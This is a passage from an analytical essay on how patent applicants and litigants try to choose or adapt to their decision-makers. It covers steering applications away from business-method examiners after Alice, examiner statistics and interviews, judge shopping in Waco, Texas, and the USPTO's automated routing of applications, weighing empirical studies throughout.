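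But nobody filed the claims, so this tests the software, not the patent office. Even for the detailed version, the program gave about a third of the probability to units outside its top two. A reader asked in the comments whether anyone had data on the forecasts' accuracy, which is what a buyer would most need to know. A unit's allowance rate also depends on the applications it receives. If business-method units get weaker applications, that accounts for part of the 40-point gap, and a given application would gain less than 40 points by moving.

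Getting an application into a chosen unit doesn't determine which examiner handles it. IPWatchdog's *Avoiding Alice Rejections with Predictive Analytics* compares two examiners in the same business-method unit, each with more than five years' experience there and roughly the same number of cases. One allowed 31% of applications and the other 6.5%. Some attempts to steer applications away from a unit fail altogether. A practitioner who specializes in business methods recalled a large credit card company whose chief patent counsel was confident that its outside lawyers knew how to avoid the business-method units. When the practitioner looked up the company's filings, the patent office was still classifying them as business methods.

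### The move away from class 705

Class 705 covers data processing for finance, business practice, management and pricing, and the office had given its applications an extra review since 2000. Applicants gained a much stronger reason to avoid the class in June 2014, when the Supreme Court decided *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*. Under that ruling, an examiner asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether the claim adds an inventive concept that makes it eligible for a patent. IPWatchdog's *Post-Alice, Allowances are a Rare Sighting in Business-Method Art Units* (2014) reported that allowances in those units fell sharply as a share of all allowances and office actions. The 2016 analysis that compared the two examiners found that nearly half of all applications with an Alice rejection were in class 705. It identified "loan" and "auction" as words strongly associated with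 the class and recommended changing such words.

Filings then appeared to fall sharply. The figure in Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice* is for class 705. *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) compares the year or so after the *Alice* ruling with the same length of time before it. Average monthly filings fell by 38% in business methods generally, 58% in finance and 79% in e-commerce. In health-care business methods, the median fell from 237 applications a month to 27.

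The true fall was probably smaller. Kesan and Wang used records of office actions from 2012 to 2016, and they acknowledge that examination delays may have lowered their counts for the later period. The average wait for a first action was about eighteen months, so an application from June 2015 would have received its first action around December 2016, just as the data end. Many applications from that month would therefore be missing. The undercount would grow each month and could exaggerate the gradual decline that Kesan and Wang describe, in which the fall grew from 24% in July 2014 to 48% in January 2015.

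The bioinformatics figures give another reason for caution. Filings were 49% below average in June 2014, but the Court did not rule until June 19. If applicants normally file evenly through the month, even a complete halt after the ruling would have cut June's filings by only a little over a third, so something else must also have contributed to the drop.

If filings in class 705 really did fall by half, companies may have reworded the missing applications so that they went to other classes, or may have decided not to file them. Only the rewording is targeted drafting. An anonymous practitioner on IPWatchdog described both, saying that the firm did everything it could to stay out of the business-method units and had also dropped some applications and replaced them with others. If rewording were the main cause, filings in neighboring computing classes should have risen. Kesan and Wang report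 that software filings fell too, which counts against a large shift into those classes, although the same undercount could hide a modest rise.

The rejections weakly suggest otherwise. If companies had mainly dropped their worst applications, those they still filed should have done better. But in finance and e-commerce, where filings fell especially far, applications filed after the ruling were more likely than earlier ones to be rejected as ineligible. We might expect this if drafters had reworded what they could to move it out of those areas, leaving the applications that were plainly about business. However, examiners were also applying a stricter test, which could have increased rejections without any steering.

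Changes in the language of patents are not decisive evidence either. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) found that the first independent claim of issued patents, which had averaged about 250 words from 2010 to 2014, grew by 8.5% between 2015 and 2016 and by another 16% the following year. The number of different words also rose, so the added length was not just repetition. The article attributes this to more careful drafting. However, issued patents contain the claims as they stood after examination, and many of these applications must have been filed before the Alice ruling, so examiners may have forced applicants to add much of the extra detail. The article also found more uses of "artificial intelligence" in titles, abstracts and claims, but its sample was small, and more people were working on artificial intelligence at the time.

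There is better evidence that applicants respond to what a group of examiners wants. Maslar and Mehta (2016) studied applications from the four years before and after *Bilski v. Kappos*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on business methods. Examiners of business methods continued to rely on an older test of whether a process used a machine or transformed something. Applicants in that field became more likely to mention machines or transformations, compared with applicants in medical diagnostics. This shows that drafters adapted their wording to the examiners' habits, but not that the new wording sent their applications to different examiners.

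Two attorneys at Harness IP, Monte Falcoff and Ravi Sinha, said in 2017 that they had seen no significant increase in steering after Alice. But they also said that attorneys had steered applications for years to reach units with shorter queues or friendlier examiners, so the practice may already have been common. Commenters on IPWatchdog complained that the business-method units had been hostile for at least a decade. If careful drafters already avoided those units, the ruling would have changed the behavior of only the less careful ones. Some applicants clearly did steer around class 705, but we can't tell how many from the fall in filings. To find out, researchers would have to compare the full texts of applications from before and after the ruling and check whether inventions that once went to class 705 began to appear elsewhere.

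### Is targeted drafting ordinary advocacy?

When IPWatchdog published its advice on avoiding class 705, one reader asked why attorneys were trying to sneak patents past the office when courts would refuse to enforce them. Another replied that there was nothing sneaky about "tailoring a patent application to give the applicant the best chance". Attorneys can usually describe an invention accurately in several ways, and clients pay them to choose among those descriptions. Defenders of the practice also argue that the business-method examiners were refusing inventions that deserved patents, so avoiding those examiners corrected an error.

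Drafting for a class may even improve the application. The specialist in business methods said he questioned a client's developers until he understood why they had built a financial system the way they did, then based the application on that technical core. He thought examiners appreciated applications that were clearly about subjects they knew, and that these cases went faster. However, claims built around technology may cover less of the business idea. Falcoff advised putting coverage of the client's actual product ahead of the choice of art unit.

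IPWatchdog's 2017 article argues that drafters who emphasize technical terms to stay out of class 705 can hide what an invention is for. The public is supposed to learn something from a patent in return for the owner's exclusive rights, and it learns less if the text disguises the invention's purpose. The examination may suffer too. If a company's real contribution is a new way of pricing electricity but its attorney presents it as an improvement to charging equipment, an examiner of charging equipment may never search for earlier pricing methods. Leaving out the billing step isn't misleading, though, if the contribution really is the equipment.

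Sinha, a former examiner, said that examiners can send an application elsewhere if it is too far outside their expertise. This should catch the worst mismatches, but he added that some examiners will keep a case that fits the general framework of their field. The defenders' other argument, that the business-method units were wrong, is harder to assess. If one unit allowed 40% of applications and another allowed 80%, the first could be too strict, the second could be too lenient, or both could be correctly judging different inventions.

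## How do applicants adapt to the examiner they have?

Most applicants learn their examiner's name from the first office action. By then it is largely too late for grader selection, but they can still try tailoring, which means fitting the work to one grader's known habits to raise the chance of approval. Feng and Jaravel estimated how much examiners in the same art unit and year differ in their grounds for rejecting claims, after removing the variation that chance would produce. One standard deviation across examiners was 25% of the average rate for obviousness rejections and 48% for rejections of claims as vague. An attorney whose examiner often objects to vague claims could define every term before arguing about anything else.

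It is harder to show that attorneys learn examiners' habits and benefit from them. An attorney who writes clear claims will do better before every examiner, and an examiner who hopes to work for a law firm may go easy on that firm's applications regardless of the claims. In grant rates, either effect could look like attorneys tailoring applications to their examiners.

### Statistics and interviews

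IPWatchdog's 2023 conference session *Practical Tips for Increasing Patent Allowance Rates* called knowing your examiner the "first commandment of patent prosecution". Attorneys can buy statistics on examiners, and Stephenson describes how he uses them in *The Examiner Interview Index*. He took LexisNexis data on 5,339 active examiners in May 2022 and calculated how often each one allowed an application immediately after an interview with the applicant. One examiner allowed applications after 149 of 240 interviews, or 62%. The average was 59%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Stephenson requests interviews with examiners at 60% or above and prefers to appeal early when an examiner's rate is lower.

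The rule compares the examiner with other examiners, but the attorney can't switch examiners and needs to know whether an interview works better than another move before the same one. If an examiner allows 45% of applications after an interview and would allow 20% after a written reply, the interview is still worth requesting. Some of the spread between examiners is also noise, since the rate for an examiner with only twenty interviews could easily be eleven points off by chance. Stephenson supports the rule with his own long experience and doesn't test whether it wins more patents, so his paper is good evidence that attorneys try to tailor their approach but weak evidence that they succeed.

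Interviews give the applicant more specific information. Tu (2021), in *Patent Examination and Examiner Interviews*, explains that applicants have a right to one after the first office action, but the examiner can refuse one after a final rejection. Most take place by telephone and last about half an hour. The applicant can try out new claim wording and hear the objections at once, and some examiners suggest wording they would accept. The written summary seldom records the arguments in detail. Applicants like this because courts can later use their written statements to narrow a patent, but it also leaves other attorneys with little to learn about the examiner from the file. The share of closed cases that had included an interview rose from under 20% in 2008 to over 35% by 2019.

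Tu describes two applications for methods of testing cells that went to the same examiner. One applicant argued in writing and got his patent after four office actions and 757 days. The other held an interview, adopted the examiner's suggestions, and needed one office action and 269 days. The slower application faced an extra rejection over whether its subject could be patented, so the interview may not explain the whole difference. Tu then took about 1.1 million applications that had interviews and compared each with its examiner's average. Those applications needed far fewer office actions to reach a grant or an abandonment.

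This comparison accounts for differences between examiners but not between applications. Applicants may ask for an interview when they are already close to agreement. *The Effectiveness of Examiner Interviews* (2009), an earlier analysis on the patent law blog Patently-O, covered about 17,000 applications filed from 2000 to 2005. Those with an interview before any final rejection had the same 70% grant rate as those without one. Interviews at that stage may therefore speed up the decision more than they change it.

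Applicants can also benefit from negotiating without knowing the examiner beforehand. ASME's *Closing the Gender Patenting Gap* reports on inventors who applied without an attorney and received extra help from the patent office. Both men and women won more patents with the help, and for women the increase was more than 12 percentage points, mainly because they negotiated successful changes to their claims. Inventors without attorneys probably knew little about their examiner's habits, so the gains seem to come from better work in general rather than from adapting to a particular examiner.

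### Amendments, continued examination and appeals

Applicants learn something from each rejection about how broad a claim the examiner will allow. Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, points out that an applicant who wants the broadest possible patent, and can afford several rounds, will narrow the claims only a little at a time. Suppose the owner of a new valve first claims every valve with a spring, then every valve with a coiled spring, then only those with a coiled spring inside the housing. If the examiner allows the third version, the owner has found roughly the broadest claim this examiner will accept, despite knowing nothing about the examiner at the start.

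The records fit this account but don't prove it. In Wilson-deGrazia's data, applications went through more rounds when their independent claims (those that stand on their own) were shorter, and so usually broader. Going from one examiner action to three was associated with about 30 extra words in the shortest independent claim of the final patent. But an invention close to earlier work would need more rounds and more narrowing even if its owner conceded as much as was sensible each time.

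After a final rejection, the applicant can pay for more rounds with a request for continued examination. An attorney writing on the legal commentary site JD Supra advises against trying to talk the examiner out of the rejection. One examiner had told the attorney that he hadn't withdrawn any final rejections that fiscal year. The attorney suggests agreeing on an amendment in an interview before filing the request, so that the examiner receives claims they have already approved and can earn credit by allowing them. This strategy responds more to the office's count system, which applies to all examiners, than to one examiner's taste. The attorney also advises checking the examiner's seniority, because junior examiners need someone else's signature.

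The chance to keep negotiating may make examination less effective. The University of Akron's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* summarizes a model of these negotiations. In the model, examiners screen applications fairly well, largely because they are well motivated, but restricting negotiation could improve the results.

When an applicant appeals, other examiners discuss the case with the one who rejected it before the appeal board hears it. Stephenson found that in about 70% of appeals, the examiner allowed the application or reopened the examination before the board decided. Applicants did only about five percentage points worse against examiners with below-average interview records, so examiners who rarely give way in telephone interviews aren't much harder to beat on appeal.

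The applicant's remaining choice is to abandon the application and perhaps file a new one. A new application has a later filing date, so anything published in the meantime, possibly including the first application, counts as prior art. A continuation keeps the original filing date but almost always goes to the same examiner.

### Continuations and the value of a lenient draw

An applicant who drew a lenient examiner can get the same one again by filing a continuation, while one who drew a strict examiner will probably face the same strictness. The potential for reuse is large because, as Patently-O's *The Third Way* (2026) notes, most US applications belong to families of related applications, such as continuations.

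Applicants raise their average grant rate by choosing when to file. Returning to the same examiner doesn't raise it by itself, because strict examiners get their cases back too. The three invented examiners from before, Adams, Chen and Baker, grant 75%, 67.5% and 45% of applications. In this example, each is equally likely to get a first application, and the chance of a grant depends only on the examiner.

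| Who files a continuation | Average chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every applicant | 62.5% |
| Only applicants whose first application succeeded | 65.1% |
| Only applicants who know they have Adams | 75% |

A first success raises the average by less than three points because it is weak evidence of leniency. Baker grants applications nearly half the time, so 24% of successful applicants had Baker. An attorney who can look up examiners' published statistics can identify Adams immediately, and therefore gains much more than one who relies on a single result.

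Real applicants know more than this example allows. They have the examiner's written reasons and a set of claims that the examiner accepted, so they can start the continuation from that wording and ask for something slightly broader. Tailoring an application to the examiner in this way would be hard to detect, because an invention that deserved one patent may well deserve another, so continuations could succeed more often even if applicants knew nothing about the examiner.

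None of the studies discussed here tests whether applicants file more continuations when their first application goes to a lenient examiner. Art units with last-digit assignment would again be a good place to test this. The result would need careful interpretation, because a strict examiner who allows only narrow claims also gives the applicant a reason to file a continuation for the rest, which could hide any tendency to return to lenient examiners.

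### Examiner's amendments

Examiners sometimes contact the applicant before the first office action to propose changes that would make the claims acceptable. If the applicant agrees, the examiner writes the changes into the notice of allowance as an examiner's amendment. *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu, 2021) studies this practice. An earlier version, in Wilson-deGrazia's thesis, covers 4.64 million applications that received a first action between 2001 and 2017. Examiners allowed 8.8% of them in that first action, and about a quarter of those allowances came with an examiner's amendment.

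This weakens one of the arguments that senior examiners do less work. Lemley and Sampat had treated patents granted without an earlier rejection as if they involved no negotiation, but some of them did. The thesis chapter compares the same examiners' decisions as they gain experience and are promoted. In its preferred sample of new applications, each additional year of experience raised the chance of an examiner's amendment by 0.16 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the chance of an immediate allowance without changes. Examiners at the highest grade studied were still 2.0 percentage points more likely than those at a junior grade to allow an application without changes, and the gap was 3.3 points when amended allowances were included.

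Examiners don't seem to allow much broader claims when they settle early. Applications with an examiner's amendment gained about 15 fewer words in their shortest independent claim than those allowed after one rejection, but examiners probably choose this route for applications that were already close to acceptable. To allow for this, the chapter used each examiner's rate of amendments in other cases to predict the choice in the current one. The difference was then no longer significant, and the estimates ruled out a shortfall of more than about seven to ten words. Word counts are only a rough measure of breadth, and they can't show whether the examiner missed an earlier invention.

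In this study, the examiner is the one who learns. Experienced examiners may be quicker to see which part of an application they could allow, and more confident about proposing it. They also have an incentive to propose it, because an allowance at the first action earns the full two counts at once, instead of over a rejection and a later allowance. Applicants gain too, since an examiner's amendment cut the wait after the first action by more than half compared with a single rejection. But they can accept a good offer without knowing the examiner's habits.

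### Examiners who later join law firms

Many examiners leave to work for the law firms that file applications, usually for much higher pay. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over one million applications from late 2001 to 2015 with lists of licensed patent practitioners, which show where former examiners went. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms. The lower figure accounts for each examiner's overall generosity and each firm's overall success.

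Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners who went on to work for a firm had also granted about five percentage points more applications from other firms in its ZIP code, which never hired them. A firm might do well before an examiner it later hires because its attorneys have learned that person's habits, and it might then hire the examiner because the two sides already know each other. That doesn't as easily explain the favorable treatment of the other firms, which had no obvious reason to know the examiner's habits unusually well but were places where the examiner might have wanted to work.

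The timing supports the same conclusion, since the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Departing examiners were also more generous to firms near the colleges they had attended, where they were more likely to work later. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests they were weaker, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

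This is good evidence of influence over an examiner's incentives but not of tailoring, because the firms didn't have to change anything in their applications. They may not even have tried to influence the examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would look the same in the data as an explicit deal.

Former examiners could still help their new employers by explaining how their old colleagues think, and law firms advertise how many former examiners they employ. The raw figures don't show an obvious benefit. Among 22 firms that often hired examiners, Finnegan Henderson hired the most, 48, and had the lowest grant rate, 54%. The firms work in different technologies, so this comparison doesn't show whether inside knowledge helps.

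### When promotional language backfires

Applicants can also misjudge what examiners like. Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, counted how often 135 promotional adjectives, such as "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented", appeared in 2.75 million US applications filed from 2010 to 2023. Earlier research had linked such words to greater success in applications for research funding. But the fifth of patent applications with the fewest promotional words had a grant rate 5.5 percentage points higher than similar applications in the fifth with the most.

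The negative reaction to promotional words was strongest among examiners who had handled the fewest applications. It weakened with experience, and among the most experienced fifth, promotional words went with a slightly higher chance of a grant. Male examiners were also a little more tolerant of them than female examiners. An attorney who knew the examiner's experience might want to write differently for a newcomer than for a veteran. But applicants write the description before they know who will read it, and Zhao and colleagues don't show that anyone adjusted it to the examiner. For most applicants, the useful lesson would be to cut the promotional adjectives, which improves drafting in general.

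Even that lesson holds only if the promotional words caused the rejections. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for many features of the applications, inventors and attorneys, but the wording wasn't randomly assigned. Applications with more promotional words were also less likely to change owners and less likely to win on appeal, by similar margins, and the original examiner makes neither decision. Buyers and appeal judges may share examiners' dislike of hype, or these applications may be weaker in ways the adjustments missed. Zhao and colleagues reply that promotional applications scored higher on novelty and later citations, but the differences were small. One percentage point more promotional words was associated with a rise of 0.37 percentile points in an application's novelty and 1.45 in a patent's citations.

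### Repeated meetings between attorneys and examiners

There is little direct evidence that attorneys learn an individual examiner's habits. The most natural place to look is among attorneys who deal with the same examiner many times. Wilson-deGrazia's thesis mentions in a footnote that an examiner might come to recognize a law firm and grant its applications more readily, but does not test this. Such an effect would also be a change in the examiner rather than in the attorney's work.

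A proper test of adaptation would follow pairs of attorneys and examiners from their first case together to about their tenth. If the attorney's results improved equally with other examiners, the attorney was getting better in general. If the examiner also granted more applications from other attorneys over the same period, the examiner was becoming more lenient. An improvement only within the pair could still come from familiarity or favor rather than adaptation, so researchers would also have to read the attorney's replies. For example, an attorney who is adapting to an examiner who often rejects claims as vague should begin to define terms more carefully in replies to that examiner than in replies to others.

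## Did changing how cases are assigned stop applicants from choosing their grader?

People can choose their grader only if they can predict, at least roughly, who will decide their case. In October 2020, the US patent office made this more predictable by replacing a process that had often resembled a lottery with an automated matching rule. In July 2022, a federal court in Texas began assigning patent suits to judges at random. The Texas reform concerns judges and owners of existing patents, not examiners and applicants, but it is the cleaner test because the rule changed on a known date and the court then assigned most new cases at random.

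### One judge in Waco

A patent owner who sues an American company for infringement must file in a federal district where the company has its legal home or a regular place of business. The Western District of Texas covers more than fifty counties and includes Austin, a major technology center, so owners could sue many large companies there. They could also pick any of its seven divisions. The Waco division had a single judge, Alan Albright, who joined the court in September 2018 after nearly two decades as an intellectual property litigator. Anyone who filed a patent suit in Waco was almost certain to get him.

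Albright said in interviews and speeches that he wanted patent cases. In the year before he arrived, the whole district received 17 patent suits a quarter. Over the next three years it received about 140 a quarter, and by 2021, 25% of all American patent suits were in Waco. Helmers and Love (2025), in *Welcome to Waco! The impact of judge shopping on litigation*, found that the chance to choose Albright increased the number of suits. Patent owners would not otherwise have filed about a third of the total, and would have filed the rest in other courts.

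On July 25, 2022, after complaints from senators, the district's chief judge ordered that patent suits filed in Waco be assigned at random among the district's twelve judges. *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026) reports that filings in the district then fell significantly, both because fewer patent owners sued there and because those who remained sued less often. The figures that follow come from the study's December 2024 draft, *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024). Helmers and Love acknowledge funding from a trade association for computer and communications companies, which patent owners often sue.

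After the order, Albright's share of Waco's new cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%. The study compares the change in the Western District's monthly filings with the change in other districts over the same period, which removes any nationwide rise or fall. It estimates that the order cut filings by about 54 a month, from 76 to 22, or 71%. As a check, Ganglmair and colleagues built an artificial comparison court from the ten next most popular districts, weighted so that its filings tracked the Western District's before the order. Afterwards, the comparison court's filings stayed roughly flat, while the Western District's dropped immediately.

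### Related cases

The 71% probably overstates the fall in total filings. For the period after the order, Ganglmair and colleagues left out related cases, in which the patent owner was already suing over at least one of the same patents, because the court didn't assign these at random. They don't mention leaving out related cases from before the order, so the average of 76 appears to include them.

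Many of the suits were related to earlier cases. The data company RPX found in *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases* (2023) that Albright was still receiving about half of Waco's patent suits, more than five times as many as the next judge. The district was sending him suits that shared patents and parties with cases he already had. If he received all the related suits and 11% of the new ones, about 44% of Waco's suits must have been related. Adding these to the 22 new suits a month gives a total of about 39, so filings fell by roughly half. This estimate is rough because RPX's count covers the first seven months, when many of Albright's older cases were still open, and because some related suits went to other judges.

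The related-case exception works much like the patent office's practice of returning continuations to the original examiner. A patent owner whose case went to Albright before the reform could keep him for further suits over the same patent. Fewer owners should be able to do this as the old cases close. According to Patent Progress (2024), an industry group's blog, a later court order also requires plaintiffs who want to return to Albright to give "sufficient legal and factual justification".

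### Which owners stopped suing

Most patent owners who had sued in Waco before the order stopped filing new cases there. The draft reports that an earlier plaintiff's likelihood of filing fell by 59% and that suits per plaintiff fell by 67%. The second figure is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to a fall of about 49%. Companies that specialize in enforcing patents cut their filings by about as much as plaintiffs in general.

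A simple model in the draft suggests why owners might give up a suit instead of taking it elsewhere. An owner who goes to trial may win a prize, but an owner who loses may also lose the patent, along with any future income from it. The expected gain from a trial is therefore:

chance of winning × prize − chance of losing × chance of invalidation × income lost − legal costs

If the result is negative, the owner can't credibly threaten to go to trial, so the defendant has no reason to settle and the owner doesn't sue. The model assumes that invalidation is less likely before Albright than before other judges. The table below applies the draft's illustrative values to a prize of $1 million. The owner wins half the time and pays $250,000 in costs. When the owner loses, the chance of invalidation is 12.5% before Albright and 25% before any other judge.

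| Income lost if the court invalidates the patent | Albright for certain | One chance in ten of Albright | Another court, same prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $125,000 | $12,500 | $0 |
| $3 million | $62,500 | −$106,250 | −$125,000 |

The owner with $2 million at stake still gains a little by suing in Waco after the reform. The owner with $3 million at stake would have sued there before, but now would sue only if they could win more in another court. Random assignment should therefore discourage owners of valuable patents that might not survive a challenge from suing.

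The evidence for this is moderate. Patents in suits filed after the order belonged to smaller families, which suggests lower value. They had also gone through fewer rounds of continued examination, which the draft treats as a sign of a sounder patent. But ten of the sixteen characteristics compared did not change significantly, including the allowance rate of the examiner who had granted the patent. The data therefore don't show that Albright had especially attracted patents from lenient examiners.

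It is less clear how many of the missing suits went to other courts. Ganglmair and colleagues found no obvious rise in filings elsewhere up to October 2023 and concluded that patent owners had mostly stopped suing. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that two-thirds of Albright's additional cases would otherwise have gone to other courts. Plaintiffs may also have moved to other courts after the study period ended. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) describes plaintiffs leaving the Western District and filing large numbers of cases in another Texas court.

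### What owners valued in Albright

Before the reform, researchers couldn't isolate Albright's effect on cases by comparing his with other judges', because patent owners had chosen him. If they brought him unusually weak patents, for example, his results would partly reflect that weakness. Random assignment removed this problem for new cases, and Ganglmair and colleagues compared judges on 198 of them.

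Albright differed most clearly from his colleagues in speed. He scheduled the hearing on the meaning of disputed claim terms 100 days earlier than they did, and the trial 212 days earlier. The average trial date in the sample was 800 days after filing. These are planned dates, and many cases settle first, but an early date can help the patent owner even if no trial takes place. A defendant can ask the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to reconsider a patent, which takes about eighteen months, but the board has often refused when a trial would finish first. Albright's standard schedule put the trial about eighteen months after the first case management conference, so an owner who chose him could often avoid the board, a second grader, as well.

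Lawyers also believed that Albright was reluctant to pause a case for the board or to invalidate a patent as an abstract idea. The study reports that defendants before him filed significantly fewer motions of both kinds, by 1.8 and 2.4 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the estimates and their margins of error are consistent with a total of only three motions to pause and four on abstract ideas, all before other judges. If the judge made no difference and Albright had 11% of the cases, there would still be about a 63% chance that he received none of the four abstract-idea motions. The study found no significant difference in how often defendants asked to move the case to another court or how often cases settled.

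A lawyer quoted by Texas Lawbook said that Albright had ruled for defendants in at least 81% of the patent cases he decided on the merits, five percent above the national average. This doesn't show that he was strict, since patent owners may have brought him weaker patents. Owners could still value his court without expecting to win a judgment there, because a fast and expensive case pressures the defendant to settle. His rate of rulings for owners would therefore leave out much of what attracted them to his court.

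### Another single-judge division

The order covered Waco but not Midland-Odessa, a single-judge division of the same district. Its judge, David Counts, was also a former patent litigator. One week after the Waco order took effect, he adopted patent rules based largely on Albright's, according to RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright's Caseload in 2024*. Ganglmair and colleagues saw no shift to other divisions by October 2023, but Counts received more new patent cases than Albright in the second half of 2024. Scherer (2026) reports in *Texas court order reshapes patent venue strategy after Albright pullback* that a new assignment order has made Midland-Odessa an option for patent owners who want to know their judge in advance.

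Random assignment sharply reduced patent owners' ability to choose their judge in the cases it covered, but left other ways to get a known judge. The study also can't show how much randomness a court needs. One bill in Congress would cap any judge's chance of receiving a case at 25%, whereas the Waco reform cut Albright's chance from 100% to about 11%. A 25% chance might discourage most of the owners whom the Waco reform discouraged, or far fewer. Waco may provide little more evidence on this question, because Albright is expected to leave. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026) reported that he said in April 2026 that he intended to leave the bench at the end of August.

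### How the patent office matches applications to examiners

The USPTO changed its assignment process to match the technologies in each application to an examiner's expertise, not to stop applicants from choosing their examiner. The old process relied on a single classification symbol, based on the most comprehensive claim, and on a supervisor's choice. The new system assigns most new applications directly to an examiner.

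The office first classifies the application under the Cooperative Patent Classification, which more than 45 patent offices use. It usually assigns several classification symbols and marks those that represent what the application claims. AI suggests symbols and helps to identify the claimed subject matter, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *USPTO's New Process for Docketing Patent Applications to Examiners* (2022), a law firm presentation by a former patents commissioner and a colleague.

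The system then compares the symbols with each examiner's portfolio, a profile of the technologies in the applications that person has handled. The portfolio changes as the examiner takes on new work. The USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications* explains that the system also weighs the size of the examiner's docket, the backlog in the field and whether the application is a continuation. An examiner who thinks a symbol is wrong must challenge it. If the challenge succeeds before the first office action, the system may send the application to someone else.

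The manual lists these factors but not their weights. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new application claims a valve with an electronic sensor, and the system adds up the shares of each examiner's past work in valves and in electronic sensors.

| Examiner | Past work on valves | Past work on sensors | Match if the claims include the sensor | Match if they don't | Applications waiting |
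|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 50% | 10% | 60% | 50% | 90 |
| Baker | 30% | 25% | 55% | 30% | 40 |
| Chen | 5% | 60% | 65% | 5% | 60 |

On expertise alone, Chen gets the application if the claims include the sensor, and Adams gets it if they don't. An attorney who knew this could drop the sensor to reach Adams, the most lenient of the three in the earlier example. But Adams also has the longest queue, and if the system gives that enough weight, the application could go to Baker, the strictest. The attorney would then have given up part of the claims and gotten a stricter examiner than Chen.

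Pairolero and de Grazia studied the change in their paper *Automated Routing, Patent Examiner Specialization, and Quasi-Random Assignment at the USPTO* (*Research Policy*, 2026). According to Sithole's summary of their results, new applications became more similar to the assigned examiner's earlier work, and the system effectively ended quasi-random assignment, which had been close enough to chance for researchers to use. Sithole therefore excluded applications that first reached an examiner's docket after September 2020 from his analysis of grants.

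### Expertise against unpredictability

Matching applications more closely to examiners' past work should help them. Someone who has examined hundreds of valve applications probably knows where to look for earlier valves and is less likely to mistake a standard part for a new idea. But closer matching doesn't by itself show that decisions have improved since 2020. Researchers would have to check those decisions against a reference grader, such as the European Patent Office.

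The drawback is that an application's text can now influence which examiner gets it, as well as which technology group it goes to. In art units that assigned applications by the last digit of their serial number, an attorney could target the unit but not a particular examiner. A fixed matching rule lacks that randomness, and outsiders can reconstruct much of an examiner's portfolio from published patents.

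There is only thin evidence that assignment became easier to predict. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's Increased Automation of Patent Assignments is Good* (2022) found that a commercial tool's forecasts of which art unit would get an application had grown more accurate over two years, although the tool's method hadn't changed. The test counted a forecast as correct if any of five guesses was right. A reader pointed out that the graph had no error bars, so the improvement could be noise. The article suggests that full automation might make the individual examiner predictable too, but it doesn't test this.

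Attorneys probably can't predict the examiner with certainty while assignments depend partly on examiners' dockets, because they can't know when writing an application how long each queue will be when it arrives. This uncertainty makes it harder to steer an application to a lenient examiner, but it doesn't make assignment random. If the lenient examiners in a field usually had short queues, for example, the docket rule would make them easier to reach.

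The new system also weakens some older tactics. Putting hardware claims first, as some attorneys advised, should matter less now that the office considers the whole disclosure instead of one claim. The matching factors in the manual don't include the patents an application cites, so a firm should gain little by delaying citations to patents that strict examiners handled. But a supervisor can still change an assignment and might notice those citations.

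Examiners' power to challenge a classification is another check. The law firm presentation advises attorneys not to game the system because classification is complex and has safeguards. It also advises them to draft claims using the official class definitions and to avoid accidentally claiming a business method. This advice can help an honest attorney get the right specialist, but it can also help someone trying to avoid a strict group. Reviewing and challenging classifications also takes examiners in some fields a considerable amount of time, according to an IPWatchdog commenter who identified as a primary examiner.

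The Texas court accepted the opposite trade-off. Ganglmair and colleagues describe a move from quick decisions by an expert who might be biased to slower decisions by judges with less specialized knowledge and perhaps less bias. An institution can reduce this conflict by identifying several qualified people and choosing one at random. The patent office did roughly that in the units that used the last digit of the serial number to choose among examiners with the relevant expertise. The matching system could do the same by choosing at random among the five best matches, though the average match would be slightly worse. Applicants could still steer towards a favorable group of five, but they would gain much less if each group contained both strict and lenient examiners.

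### Has examiner selection changed since 2020?

None of the studies discussed here measures how often since October 2020 applicants have influenced which examiner they get. Pairolero and de Grazia's result, as Sithole reports it, concerns how the office matches cases to examiners, not how applicants respond. Applicants may be influencing assignments more because the assignment rule is more consistent, or less because it takes more of the application into account.

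The reform also makes the question harder to study, because close matching makes an examiner's grant rate a less reliable measure of leniency. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by measuring each examiner's leniency from decisions before October 2020, then checking whether the same firms' later applications reached lenient examiners more often than other applications on very similar inventions. They would have to exclude continuations, because the system takes continuation status into account and a return to the same examiner might involve no new steering.

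The change in routing also allows a new test of Barber and Diestre's claim that firms delay citations to avoid strict examiners. If they delayed citations for that reason, the delays should have become less common once firms learned that citations no longer affected assignment.

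## Did more time, second reviewers and later challenges correct individual examiners?

Besides changing who gets a case, the patent office can act on the decisions themselves. It can give examiners more time, have a second person check their work, let others challenge the result, or charge applicants for further attempts. Several of these remedies clearly change how many patents the office grants, but it is much harder to tell whether they make individual examiners more accurate or leave applicants with less to exploit.

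### Hours per application

The best evidence concerns time. The office sets the hours an examiner should spend on an application by field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications that the office had finished with by July 2012. They compared each examiner across grades, so the results don't depend on what sort of people win promotion.

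| Pay grade | Hours, simple field (compound tools) | Hours, complex field (artificial intelligence) | Change in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
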